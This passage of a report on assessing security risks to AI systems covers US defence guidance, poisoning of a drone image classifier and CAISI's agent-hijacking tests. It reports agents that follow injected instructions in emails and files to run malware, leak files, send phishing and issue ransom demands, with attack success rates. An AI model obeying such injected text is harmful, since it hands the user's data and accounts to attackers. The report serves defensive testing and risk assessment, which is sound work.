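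The Irish document would be more useful than the British classes to a department buying a commercial chatbot. The department's staff could check who may use the chatbot, what data it can reach and what the vendor has promised. The British classes include several other attacks, such as malicious training and hardware attacks, that the department couldn't test because the vendor holds the model. It could still ask the vendor about them before signing the contract.

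A sector-wide assessment can also reveal risks that no assessor of a single system would see. NCSC-IE points out that attackers who compromised a company supplying real-time data to several public services could disrupt all of them at once. Each service's assessor might reasonably rate the supplier as a medium risk, even though the risk to the government as a whole was much larger. A central body could use such findings to decide which suppliers and systems to examine first. The choice of attacks would still depend on each system's own adversaries and what they can reach, and NCSC-IE tells public bodies to treat its assessment as a baseline and assess their own assets.

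## Risk management and testing guidance in the US Defense Department

NCSC-IE gives Irish public bodies a baseline and leaves the rest to them. The US Defense Department has a more formal process, which requires an official to authorise each system before it begins operating. The department publishes guidance on authorisation and on the tests that support it, and the two kinds of guidance treat attacks on AI quite differently.

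### How an official approves a system

For years the department has used the Risk Management Framework, a seven-step procedure from NIST. A system's owner first categorises the system by how much harm would follow if someone read its information, altered it or made it unavailable. The owner then selects security controls from a standard catalogue and adjusts the selection to suit the system. Controls are safeguards, such as encrypting stored data or limiting who can log in. Staff put the controls in place, and assessors test whether they work. An authorising official reads the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. If the official accepts it, they grant the system an authority to operate, and staff monitor the system from then on. Unfixed weaknesses go into a written plan.

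The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) adapts this procedure to AI. An AI model doesn't need its own authority to operate, but the computers and software that host it do. The team assesses the model separately and adds the evidence, including the model's source, training background and test results, to the host system's file.

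Adding a model to an approved system typically requires no new authorisation, although the authorising official can insist on one. This saves time, but a new model can change the threats to the system. If a unit added a language model to a server that had only run an image classifier, prompt injection would become possible. The official should ask for a new threat model in such a case, even if the old approval stands.

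Owners apply the measures in the guide that they judge appropriate and feasible, and each organisation sets its own tolerance for risk. An official may accept an AI system that nobody monitors if there is a written justification. But owners may not skip steps, and they must record any deviation in the system's security plan, where the official will see it.

### ATLAS and the guide's tables

The Department of Defense took the guide's threats largely from MITRE ATLAS, the public catalogue of attacks on AI. ATLAS sorts an attacker's actions into tactics (what the attacker wants to achieve at that point) and techniques (how they do it). *SAFE-AI*, a MITRE report (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), reproduces a version with 14 tactics, from reconnaissance to impact.

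One technique in ATLAS can serve several tactics. For example, model evasion appears under three, because fooling a model can let an attacker in, hide them once inside, or cause the damage they intend. MITRE includes techniques demonstrated by red teams as well as those used in real attacks, so an entry in ATLAS doesn't prove that any criminal has used the technique.

The Tailoring Guide has two tables for each of four stages in a system's life. The first matches threats to a general mitigation. The second lists controls and marks whether each applies to the infrastructure, the model or both. The control counts below include "enhancements", or additions to a basic control.

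| Stage | Threats | Controls | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and acquisition | 1 | 15 | A supplier's compromised hardware, data or model |
| Development | 4 | About 200 | Poisoning |
| Deployment and use | 23 | About 120 | Evasion |
| Monitoring | 3 | 5 | Flooding the system with junk data |

These tables rank neither attacks nor controls. The department calls the controls "security priorities" but lists them by code, so their order doesn't show which should come first. It labels the threats with letters. All 23 deployment threats share one mitigation: securing the operating environment with measures such as encryption, scanning and monitoring. The department describes the tables as a reasonable starting point, and it would be unfair to expect one ranking to suit every military system. But an assessor of any system needs to know which control counters which attack, and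 the tables don't show this.

The guide's deployment list mixes attacks with kinds of access. Alongside evasion and extraction, it includes all four techniques from the ATLAS tactic for gaining access to a model: querying the model through a programming interface, using a product that contains it, controlling the physical surroundings it senses, and obtaining the whole model. An assessor would do better to remove these four from the list and use them as levels of access in the threat model, then ask which of the remaining attacks each level allows.

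### Poisoning, from threat to control

Suppose the air force has a system that finds military vehicles in drone images, and retrains it every few months on recent images that analysts have labelled. (The example is invented.)

The guide's entry for this attack is threat 2.1.a, "Model Poisoning". An attacker who gets into the training environment adds data, changes data or labels, or alters the learning process, which may create a backdoor. Poisoned data can also come from a supplier. The general mitigation is to secure the training environment and monitor training, so that the team uses the right data and nobody makes unwanted changes.

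From there the assessor has to choose among about 200 controls, none of which is linked to this particular threat. Sensible choices would include CM-5(4), which requires two people to approve a change; SI-7(1), which checks whether anyone has altered a file; and AU-6, the review of activity logs. A team that used only the development table would miss two other useful controls. SR-4, a record of where data came from, is probably the most useful control for data from suppliers, but it appears only in the table for the previous stage. SI-10, which checks that inputs are valid, appears only in the table for the next stage.

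These controls would do a lot to stop an intruder on the training server, but much less to stop an enemy who never touches a computer. The enemy could park armoured vehicles under sheeting that makes them look like farm machinery, where drones are sure to photograph them. Analysts would label the images "tractor", and the next version of the model would learn to ignore the sheeting. The image files would be genuine and unaltered, and everyone who handled them would have permission. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the Air Force, warns of attacks of this kind, in which camouflage or deception poisons the training data.

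### How SAFE-AI selects controls

Kressel and colleagues start with threats and link each one to particular controls. They divide a system into four elements: the environment it runs in, the AI platform (its software), the model and the data. A row for each threat describes the concern, lists the relevant controls for each element, and gives the residual risk, meaning what could still go wrong with those controls in place. They identify 100 controls in NIST's catalogue that AI may affect.

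The method adds work to three of the framework's seven steps. In preparation, the organisation brings in AI specialists and reconsiders how much AI risk it will tolerate. In selection, it uses the rows to add controls to the security plan. In assessment, the assessors use prepared questions to interview the system's owner and others.

SAFE-AI has separate rows for poisoning the data and poisoning the model.

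| Element | Controls for data poisoning | Controls for model poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Network boundaries; protection of data in transit | None listed |
| Platform | None listed | None listed |
| Model | Protection of data in transit | Supply-chain controls |
| Data | Limits on what people can do without logging in; removal of unneeded functions; protection in transit; monitoring; input validation | None listed |

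Data poisoning therefore has six controls, which an assessor can reasonably examine one by one. They include input validation, which the Tailoring Guide's development table lacks.

The row for model poisoning is less satisfactory. Kressel and colleagues recommend controlling access to models and data, testing continually and recording normal performance for comparison, but the only control they list is the one for supply chains. An assessor who copied the codes into a plan and skipped the description would miss most of the advice. Both rows refer to the same ATLAS technique, "Poison Training Data", so a reader could not tell from the ATLAS code alone which set of controls the team had used.

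The entries on residual risk are probably the most useful part for test planners. For data poisoning, Kressel and colleagues warn that the trusted data used to check new data may itself be incomplete or unrepresentative. The disguised vehicles would exploit this weakness, because any check against the analysts' labels would rely on labels that were already wrong. For model poisoning, they warn that insiders may get round access controls and that an attack may escape even vigilant monitoring. A red team could treat these warnings as a list of attacks to try once the controls are in place.

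SAFE-AI doesn't rank threats either, and the number of controls it lists for each threat can't be used to rank them. It lists ten different controls for the loss of a model and one for model poisoning, which shows only that more of the ordinary safeguards apply to loss.

Kressel and colleagues wrote SAFE-AI partly because NIST had not yet published guidance on securing AI systems. *Cyber AI Profiles*, by Farmer and Abutouq, reports that NIST released a preliminary draft of such guidance, a cybersecurity profile for AI, in December 2025.

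### What testers have to try

A control can be in place and still fail to stop an attack, so the department also tests systems. Developmental testing helps engineers find and fix problems while they build a system. Operational testing shows how well the system works in realistic conditions. Live-fire testing examines whether the system would survive an attack and, for a weapon, how lethal it is.

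The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational and live-fire testing of AI. Live-fire tests must include data poisoning, interrogation (questioning a system to get information out of it), evasion, extraction and "counter-AI techniques" in general. A team therefore can't leave out evasion just because it doubts the enemy would try it. The manual doesn't rank these attacks. A separate assessment of risks to the mission informs the scope of testing, so the team still has to decide how much effort each attack deserves.

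The manual's glossary defines "extraction" as retrieving information or features from data with AI techniques, which is an ordinary use of AI and not an attack. NIST's classification, like most research, uses "model extraction" to mean stealing a model. A team that followed the glossary literally could meet the requirement without trying to copy the model.

The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. It therefore doesn't require testing for prompt injection.

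The manual is much stronger on access. The manager of each programme must make sure that testers can get the training data, the trained models and the technical specifications. Test organisations also advise on contracts, so that they can see a model's parameters and use the developer's computing environment. This access would solve the main problem with Sandia's method, which is that assessors rarely receive the resources they need. Testers also keep a set of test data that developers never see, so developers can't tune the model to pass.

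### Searching for the worst case

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) mainly offers advice rather than rules. Much of that advice concerns failures that conventional tests miss. Testers traditionally measure a system at selected points and assume that it behaves smoothly in between. That assumption holds for much of an aircraft's performance, but a machine-learning model may do well at two neighbouring points and fail badly between them.

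The department therefore suggests search-based adversarial testing, in which the result of each test determines the next input. With the drone system, a tester could change the light, the angle and the sheeting a little at a time, keep the changes that lowered the model's score for "military vehicle", and continue until the model missed the vehicle. The software tools for this need a simulated environment that the department has accredited.

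Such a search finds failures, but assessors need the threat model to judge whether an enemy could cause them. The threat model can also give them reason to treat a rare failure as more serious. The guidebook says that some of a model's worst behaviour may occur in conditions that are rare in operations, where the risk is tolerable. That is reasonable if the condition is an unusual combination of fog and low sun, but if it is a particular pattern of sheeting, an enemy who discovers it will use it as often as possible.

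The guidebook has less on poisoning. Testers who help verify training data check, among other things, whether the data have been poisoned. They can identify likely problems from a "data card", which records where a dataset came from and how the developers prepared it.

How much testers can see depends on the contract. The Department of Defense warns that its standard terms for "data" may not cover training data, and its terms for "software" may not cover the model. Testers should therefore explain early why they need both. A public request for bids can reveal to adversaries what the military cannot yet do, so the department suggests keeping sensitive requirements in classified documents.

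Both publications use fairly general threat intelligence. Under the manual, the department's intelligence office advises the director of operational testing, and each test strategy must identify measurements to repeat as threats change. In the guidebook, projections of future threats inform early decisions about whether to develop a system. This should keep a programme from ignoring its enemies, but a projection that an enemy has capable hackers isn't enough for a tester to decide whether to start with poisoning or evasion.

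The guidebook leaves AI-specific cyber risks to a separate guidebook on cyber testing. The Tailoring Guide lists a June 2025 version of that document, but only people with a department access card can open it, so outsiders can't judge how well the department covers these risks.

### Earlier advice to the Air Force

Before any of these documents appeared, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, had told the Air Force to separate practical attacks from academic ones. Their committee found in 2023 that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model were unlikely to be practical, given the protections on deployed Air Force systems. It expected most attackers to exploit ordinary weaknesses in software and networks.

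The committee qualified this finding because an enemy can prepare transfer attacks without access to the real model. Strong defences around the Air Force's network won't prevent this if a contractor built the system from a model that anyone can download.

The National Academies also proposed research on two situations for red teams. In one, the enemy cannot breach the network but can use camouflage and concealment to influence training or escape detection. In the other, the enemy tries to break in and then attacks the AI. The two situations form a simple threat model based on what the enemy can reach. Neither the Tailoring Guide's tables nor SAFE-AI's rows separate poisoning by an enemy outside the network from poisoning by an intruder inside it.

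The committee thought it impossible to test every backdoor trigger an attacker might choose. It suggested that testers instead simulate a backdoor attack that makes the model fail, and check whether a separate monitoring system detects it. This tests the defence without requiring anyone to guess the attacker's trigger.

### What has changed since

Two months after the Tailoring Guide came out, the Department of War, as the Trump administration now calls the Defense Department, announced a new approval procedure called the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. The department criticised the old framework for relying too much on "static checklists and manual processes". According to MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*, the construct replaces that framework. It has five phases, from design to operations, and ten principles, which include identifying the controls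 that matter most and using threat-informed testing. Both of these principles would help with the problems described above, although the announcement doesn't explain how to choose the controls or the threats.

The July 2025 guide follows the old framework's steps throughout. Its lists of threats and controls are still useful, but an assessor should check which approval procedure now applies before following the rest.

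The Department of War's manual on cyber testing during development, *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026), took effect on 25 February 2026. Jamison (2026), in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*, reports that it covers all of the department's systems, which would include those with AI.

The February 2025 AI guidebook seems to have had no new edition by April 2026. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* shows none, but it isn't conclusive because its entries for the same period also omit the new cyber manual.

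Reform of the authorisation process may be slow. *Outpaced*, a 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the process remains a major barrier to delivering secure systems quickly, despite decades of attempts to improve it.

### Control lists and threat-led tests

A list of controls has several advantages. Two auditors checking the same item will usually agree on whether it is there. A contractor can see what the department requires before bidding. A second unit that wants the same system can reuse the first unit's evidence, which the department encourages to avoid repeating tests. A list also helps an inexperienced team cover many items it wouldn't have thought of. Most controls guard against ordinary break-ins, which the National Academies considered the most likely route to an AI component.

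A system can satisfy every item and still be vulnerable to the attack that matters most. The drone system could pass an audit of its passwords, logs and encryption while its training data filled up with images of disguised vehicles. Reusing evidence can cause the same problem. Approval from a unit that trained the model once, on its own photographs, is little help in judging the risk of poisoning in a unit that retrains it on images from a war zone.

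A threat-led plan starts with the enemy, so it is more likely to include the sheeting. But its contents depend on who writes it, and military specialists could easily disagree as much as the British security professionals described earlier. An authorising official who isn't a specialist would struggle to tell a careful plan from a careless one. Part of the reasoning may also rest on secret intelligence that other assessors can't check.

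The department can do both. The Tailoring Guide's development table already lists penetration testing and, for AI models, threat modelling among its roughly 200 controls. This makes the threat model a formal part of the approval, but an auditor can mark the control as met because the document exists, even if it is poor.

It would be better to use the control list as a minimum and the threat model to choose which controls to attack first. For the drone system, testers could slip 50 altered images into the training folder and see whether the integrity check caught them. They could then photograph some disguised trucks, send the pictures through the normal labelling process, and see whether anyone noticed. Each test would produce a result that an auditor could read and another team could try to reproduce. The official would also learn whether the controls stop the attack the enemy is most likely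 to try, which the list can't show.

Choosing tests would still involve judgement. The department already requires owners to record and justify departures from the control list, and it could reasonably ask the same of testers who leave out an attack.

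## US government tests of hijacked AI agents

The Defense Department's manual doesn't require tests for prompt injection, but NIST's centre for testing AI models, a civilian body, has published some since January 2025, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. NIST reports that the commerce secretary re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name on most of its published tests. The centre has since changed its name again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists evaluating the security weaknesses of other countries' systems among the centre's current duties.

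Agent hijacking is prompt injection through material that an AI agent reads. NIST's November 2026 draft gives attacks on agents their own index, but the index doesn't show how often the attacks work. CAISI's tests measured this, and the success rates changed a great deal when the testers changed their assumptions about the attacker.

### What the attacker could reach

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the January 2025 study. The team tested agents running on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model was among the best of its time at resisting hijacking. Developers have since moved on to newer models, so the figures are now useful mainly as evidence about how to test.

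The agents worked in AgentDojo, a free test environment from the university ETH Zurich. It simulates four settings (an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack) and gives the agent tools in each. In every scenario, the agent receives a legitimate task from its user and then comes across data containing an attacker's instructions. For example, a user might ask for a summary of the day's meetings, and a calendar entry might contain an instruction to send someone a file. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

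In these tests, the attacker could only put text where the agent would read it, such as in an email, a file or a website. They couldn't change the model, the developer's instructions or the user's request. Almost any outsider can send text to an agent that reads incoming email, so an assessor can rarely rule out the attack for such a system.

A threat model also states what the attacker wants, and CAISI found that AgentDojo left out some important goals. The team added three: running a program from an untrusted website on the user's computer, sending out large amounts of the user's data, and emailing a suspicious link to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often obeyed in all three cases, which the original AgentDojo could not have revealed because it did not test for these goals. CAISI also fixed faults in the existing scenarios and published the improved code as *agentdojo inspect*.

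### Newly written attacks

The strongest of AgentDojo's standard attacks hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then wrote new attacks specifically for the agent's model, and the strongest succeeded in 81%.

The team wrote the attacks using a random selection of user tasks from the office workspace and measured success on other tasks from the same setting. This matters because an attacker who sends an email usually doesn't know what the user will ask the agent to do. Success on the tasks used to write the attacks might have shown only that the attacks suited those tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the workplace either.

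The model resisted the older attacks much better than the previous version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. But developers can train a model to resist published attacks. If those attacks rarely succeed, that may show only that the developer trained against them, and a real attacker can try different ones.

The 81% figure comes from specialists at two government institutes, and CAISI doesn't say how many hours they spent. An assessor can conclude from it that a capable attacker could hijack this agent most of the time, but can't tell how many people are that capable.

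### Different harms behind one average

CAISI also looked at five of the attacker's tasks separately:

- sending a harmless email to a stranger;
- downloading and running a malicious program;
- sending a stranger the code from a two-factor login;
- sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user would meet that day;
- emailing the user's five largest files to a stranger, deleting the originals, and sending the user a ransom demand.

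The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely by task. The malicious program attack was the most worrying because it often worked and could enable many other attacks. Data theft had a low success rate, but CAISI warns against neglecting it because it would do much more damage than a harmless email.

An average success rate can hide differences in how much harm the attacks would do. Suppose testers try to hijack two agents into doing two tasks: sending a harmless email and running a malicious program. The first agent always sends the email and never runs the program, and the second does the reverse. The attacks have an average success rate of 50% against both agents, but the second agent is more dangerous.

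An agent can do harm without finishing a long task. The ransom task has several steps, and an agent that sends the files and then stops has failed to complete it but has still leaked the files. CAISI's newer tests therefore record whether an agent completed the attacker's task partially or fully.

### Repeated attempts

AgentDojo normally tries each attack once. But a language model's responses vary, so an attack that fails once may succeed if repeated. When CAISI tried each of the five tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

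Repetition matters most when the success rate is low, as a simple formula shows. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the next, all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | 25 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
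|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 12% | 39% | 92% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% | 99% |
| 5% | 72% | 99% | Almost 100% |

If a test report gives an attack a success rate of 1%, someone who can send 100 emails at no cost would still probably succeed at least once.

Real attempts are often not independent, though, as CAISI's result shows. If each attempt had a 57% chance of working, 25 independent attempts would almost certainly produce at least one success, but CAISI measured a success rate of only 80%. The 57% average probably mixed easy cases with very hard ones. Even an attack that works one time in ten would succeed at least once in 25 independent attempts 93% of the time, so some of the attacks must have worked very rarely or never.

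Attacks with the same average success rate can pose very different risks. If every agent in a department has a 1% chance of obeying each malicious email, an attacker who sends 100 emails to one agent has a 63% chance that at least one will work. If one agent in 100 always obeys and the others never do, the average is still 1%, but sending more emails to a resistant agent achieves nothing, and the attacker would do better to email each agent once. An assessor therefore needs to know whether failures occur at random or depend on the combination of agent, task and attack tested.

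An attack's success rate can also change over repeated attempts. It can rise if the attacker sees why one attempt failed and improves the next, or fall if the defender notices the first attempt and blocks the sender.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on a much larger scale in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, which analyses 271,588 attempts by 464 people to hijack 13 models in a public competition. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition with support from UK AISI and several AI developers, and CAISI contributed to the analysis. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

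Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, in scenarios with 37 different harmful actions. If they had spread these attempts evenly and each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they would have succeeded at least once with about 30 of the actions. They succeeded with 13. The comparison is rough because people chose where to spend their effort, but it suggests that successes were concentrated in a few weak spots. For each model, total successes still grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

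### What the competition assumed

The participants worked under a different threat model from the attackers in the 2025 study. Both controlled a fixed part of one email, file or web page, but the participants could also read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would rarely know so much, so Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn of conversation.

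The success rates can make the models look more secure than they are against skilled attackers. They average over everyone who took part, including beginners, and a few skilled people accounted for a large share of the successes. A skilled attacker could easily succeed more than 0.5% of the time. People also disagree more broadly about whether red teams behave like real criminals.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then gave the user a final answer that didn't reveal it. Whether or not the answer revealed it, Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official success rate, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did so in between 1% and 3%. The stricter figure is the right one for assessing an attacker who needs to stay hidden for months. The looser one is better for an agency worried about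 an irreversible payment, because the money is gone even if the user finds out a minute later.

The researchers then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, but none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also highlights this pattern. An agency with a weak model should therefore assume that attackers may use attacks they developed on other models. Such an attack might succeed on the first attempt, which no limit on attempts would prevent.

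### The DeepSeek comparison

In September 2025, CAISI used hijacking tests to compare Chinese and American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Testers gave the agents ordinary tasks in a simulated environment, along with malicious instructions designed to divert them. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

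Agents that used R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as those that used the leading American models. A ratio like this is hard to use in a ranking without the underlying rates, which could be 6% against 0.5%, or 96% against 8%. At 6%, limits on repeated attempts might help a good deal, but at 96% the agent would be unsafe to use with any outside material.

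CAISI tested jailbreaking separately. When attacked with a common technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The user is the attacker in jailbreaking but the victim in hijacking. The hijacking result therefore matters more for an office that trusts its staff but uses an agent to read mail from the public.

The evaluation also had a political purpose. It responded to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary announced that "American AI dominates". This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but the choice of comparison models matters. CAISI tested no Google models, and in the later competition attacks succeeded more often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro than against any of the other 12 models, including the Chinese ones. Dziemian and colleagues found that a model's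 family and training seemed to matter more than its general ability. An agency should look for results on the particular model it plans to use rather than rely on the developer's nationality.

### Results for models released in 2026

DeepSeek has since released newer models, so the 12-fold difference is out of date. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 but reported only on capability and cost. The most recent government results on hijacking are in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a Chinese open-weight model released that June. In its security tests, CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with other open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4, and with closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

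CAISI now uses its own private benchmark, HijackEval, in which agents work with invented emails, calendars and documents. Its two parts correspond to the standard and newly written attacks of 2025.

In the first part, CAISI collected 31 attacks from public sources. It tried them on one group of scenarios, picked the best for each model, attacker's task and route (email, calendar entry or document), and then measured how well the chosen attack worked on a separate group of scenarios. A real attacker would also try several attacks and keep the best. None of the 31 attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

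In the second part, an automated system writes attacks tailored to each model and keeps looking for better ones. CAISI counts how many attacks the system has to test before they start to work. GLM-5.2, which had a perfect score in the first part, withstood more of these attacks than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones.

The second part covers only one attacker's task and one route, with five runs per model, so CAISI says GLM-5.2 is only "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. CAISI tested closed models with all the filters that their developers supply to the public, but added none to the open-weight models, because an organisation that runs such a model itself gets none by default. This comparison is fair for a buyer who would use either kind of model as supplied, but it doesn't show how GLM-5.2 would perform with filters the buyer added. Outsiders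 can't repeat the test because CAISI keeps it private, which also stops developers from training their models to pass it.

Attackers also have better tools now. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, published in November 2026, describes teams of AI agents that write attacks, compare results on a shared leaderboard and concentrate on whatever works. Given up to 150 attempts, a team using Google's Gemini 4 Argon hijacked agents that ran on the weaker Gemini 3.6 Flash in 97% of cases, and teams using four other models did so in 83% to 91%. Against agents that ran on Argon itself, the Argon team succeeded in 13% of cases and the others in no more than about 3%. The attacker's choice of model mattered more against the more robust defender, where the best attacker succeeded about four times as often as the next best. A threat model that describes the attacker only as "an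 outsider who can send email" doesn't specify which model the attacker uses.

The researchers believe that skill at writing these attacks correlates with skill in other areas of cybersecurity. If they are right, tests of what models can do as attackers also help assessors judge the threat to an agent. CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published one such test in July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. It measures, among other things, how well Kimi K3, a Chinese model, turns known software flaws into working attacks. It does not assess how easily someone could hijack an agent that runs on the model.

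The two institutes still work with Gray Swan. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the competition as a recurring event, with four rounds between April and August 2026. A related contest offers prizes for hijacking agents as companies deploy them, with their surrounding software. That should give assessors more realistic results than testing a model by itself.

### Setting a priority

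In a hypothetical example, a licensing office has an agent that reads applicants' emails, looks up their files and sends replies. The agent can open any applicant's file. Assessors try published attacks in 60 scenarios, and none succeeds.

The assessors can't tell whether hijacking deserves a low priority until they check what an attack on this model requires. On Japan AISI's matrix, described earlier, they could give hijacking 3 points for impact, because a hijacked agent could leak confidential files. If the attack needs advanced expertise, new techniques or special privileges, it gets 1 point for feasibility. The total of 4 is a medium risk, and the office could wait to act until it next replaces the system. If someone with basic technical knowledge could adapt an attack to the model, feasibility rises to 2 and the total to 5, which is a high risk that requires action now.

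The assessors also can't confidently rule out a success rate of nearly 5% from sixty failures. If the true rate were 5%, 60 independent trials would still all fail about one time in 20. With a 5% success rate, an applicant who sent 25 emails would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation covers only the attacks that the assessors tried.

The threat model should state how many attempts the attacker gets. Assessors should count attempts on the office's own agent across all of an attacker's accounts, since one person can write under 50 names. They should count practice attempts separately. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, an attacker can test thousands of attacks on a private copy, and the office will never see the failures. A limit on emails per applicant would slow attempts on the live system but wouldn't affect practice.

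The assessors should also record what the attacker can learn from each failed attack. An agent that replies "I can't share other applicants' files" reveals that it read and understood the attacker's instruction. A standard acknowledgement reveals much less.

The team can then choose a test that fits these details. If an applicant can realistically make 25 attempts, the testers should repeat each attack 25 times and report the results for each harm separately. They should also write some new attacks, by hand or with an automated system, before they give hijacking a low priority.

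The office can reduce the risk without waiting for a more robust model. According to a request for information in the Federal Register (2026), which cites CAISI's research on hijacking, some organisations already apply the principle of least privilege, which gives a system only the access its job requires. If the licensing agent could open only the file of the person it was replying to, an applicant who hijacked it would mostly obtain their own data. The impact score might fall from 3 to 1, and that reduction would hold even if someone published a better attack.

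## Scoring attacks with numbers in FRAME and the Common Criteria

The licensing office can use a success rate to see how often hijacking works, but not to compare hijacking with a different kind of attack, such as poisoning. To rank different kinds of attack together, assessors need a common scale. Japan AISI's matrix is a simple one, with three levels each for feasibility and impact. FRAME, a research method for rating attacks on a given AI system, has a finer scale, as does the "attack potential" score in the Common Criteria, the international rules under which governments certify IT products.

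### What goes into a FRAME score

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) is designed to give system owners a ranked list of attacks without the help of a specialist in adversarial machine learning. The owner chooses one adversary, such as a customer or an employee, and answers 33 questions. Eleven are about harm, for example how bad it would be if the adversary found out whether a record was in the training data. Another 18 cover the conditions for an attack, such as how easily the adversary could alter the training data and how much of the model's output they see. The last four describe the model and its data. ChatGPT rewords the questions to suit the system, so "inputs" becomes "reviews" if the model scores product reviews.

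The software turns the answers about harm and conditions into numbers from 0 to 1. A fixed table, which the researchers prepared with expert help, links each attack to the conditions it depends on and the harms it causes. Some attacks get a risk score of zero. For instance, if the adversary sees only the model's decisions, any attack that needs confidence scores or the model's internals scores zero.

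Success rates come from a dataset of experiments that ChatGPT extracted from papers published from 2010 onwards. The software searches for experiments that match both the attack and the system. If it finds none, it relaxes the criteria step by step and takes an average that gives closer matches more weight. For example, if attacks succeeded 60% of the time in the closer experiments and 90% in the looser ones, with weights of 3 and 1, the estimate would be (3 × 60% + 1 × 90%) / 4, or 67.5%.

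### The formula

FRAME calculates the risk score in four steps.

1. Multiply together the scores for all the conditions the attack depends on. The result is its feasibility, F. The software works out F separately for digital attacks, such as uploading an altered file, and physical ones, such as putting a sticker on an object.
2. Rescale F by comparing it with the other attacks on the list: N = (log(F + ε) − min) / (max − min). Here min and max are the lowest and highest values of log(F + ε) for any attack on the list, and ε is a small number that keeps the logarithm defined when F is zero.
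3. Multiply N by the success rate, R, to get a likelihood for each mode, digital (D) and physical (P). The overall likelihood is L = 1 − (1 − D)(1 − P).
4. Multiply L by the impact, I, and by 10. The risk score is S = 10 × L × I, with a maximum of 10.

The published formula for I seems to contain a mistake. Shapira and colleagues multiply (1 − h) for every harm the attack causes, where h is the severity the owner assigned to that harm. This product gets smaller as the harms get worse, although they say I should rise. They probably meant I to be 1 minus the product. For a single harm with a severity of 0.9, the published formula gives 0.1 and the corrected one gives 0.9.

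The rescaling in step 2 makes feasibility relative, so the easiest attack on the list always gets N = 1, even if it is hard to carry out, and the hardest always gets 0. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the owner of a system with several models could merge the models' lists into one, ordered by score. This would be risky, because an attack that scores 6 on one list may be much harder than an attack that scores 6 on another.

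### Who judged the output

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six systems in use, including a malware detector for email and a model that ranks product reviews by quality. For the review model, the adversary was someone posing as a buyer. The highest-scoring attack, at 5.984, was to reword a review repeatedly and watch where it appeared on the page. An attack that slows the system came third, at 2.849.

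Developers and researchers who worked closely with each system generally agreed that the attacks FRAME ranked highest were the most serious. But they had also filled in the questionnaire, so the rankings were partly based on their own opinions.

The other group was three experts in adversarial machine learning, who discussed each system and agreed on joint marks. They gave the rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for overall accuracy. For individual attacks in the top five, the averages were 9.2 for accuracy and 8.9 for relevance. The experts saw FRAME's answers before marking them, which makes it easier to agree with those answers. We also can't tell from joint marks how far the three disagreed. A stronger test would be to have each expert rank the attacks alone, without seeing FRAME's output, and then compare the lists.

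The experts found that the questionnaire has no question about the number of queries an attack needs, so FRAME may overrate attacks that monitoring would catch.

### Attack potential in the Common Criteria

By August 2025, 36 participants had joined the agreement on recognising Common Criteria certificates, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Some issue certificates and others only accept them. The UK stopped issuing them in 2019, partly because few developers wanted them.

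Attack potential measures the effort an attack takes. An evaluator calculates it by adding up points for the five factors in the Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022).

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find the weakness and carry out the attack | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for a fortnight and 4 for a month; then 7 for two months, 10 for three, 13 for four, 15 for five, 17 for six and 19 for anything longer |
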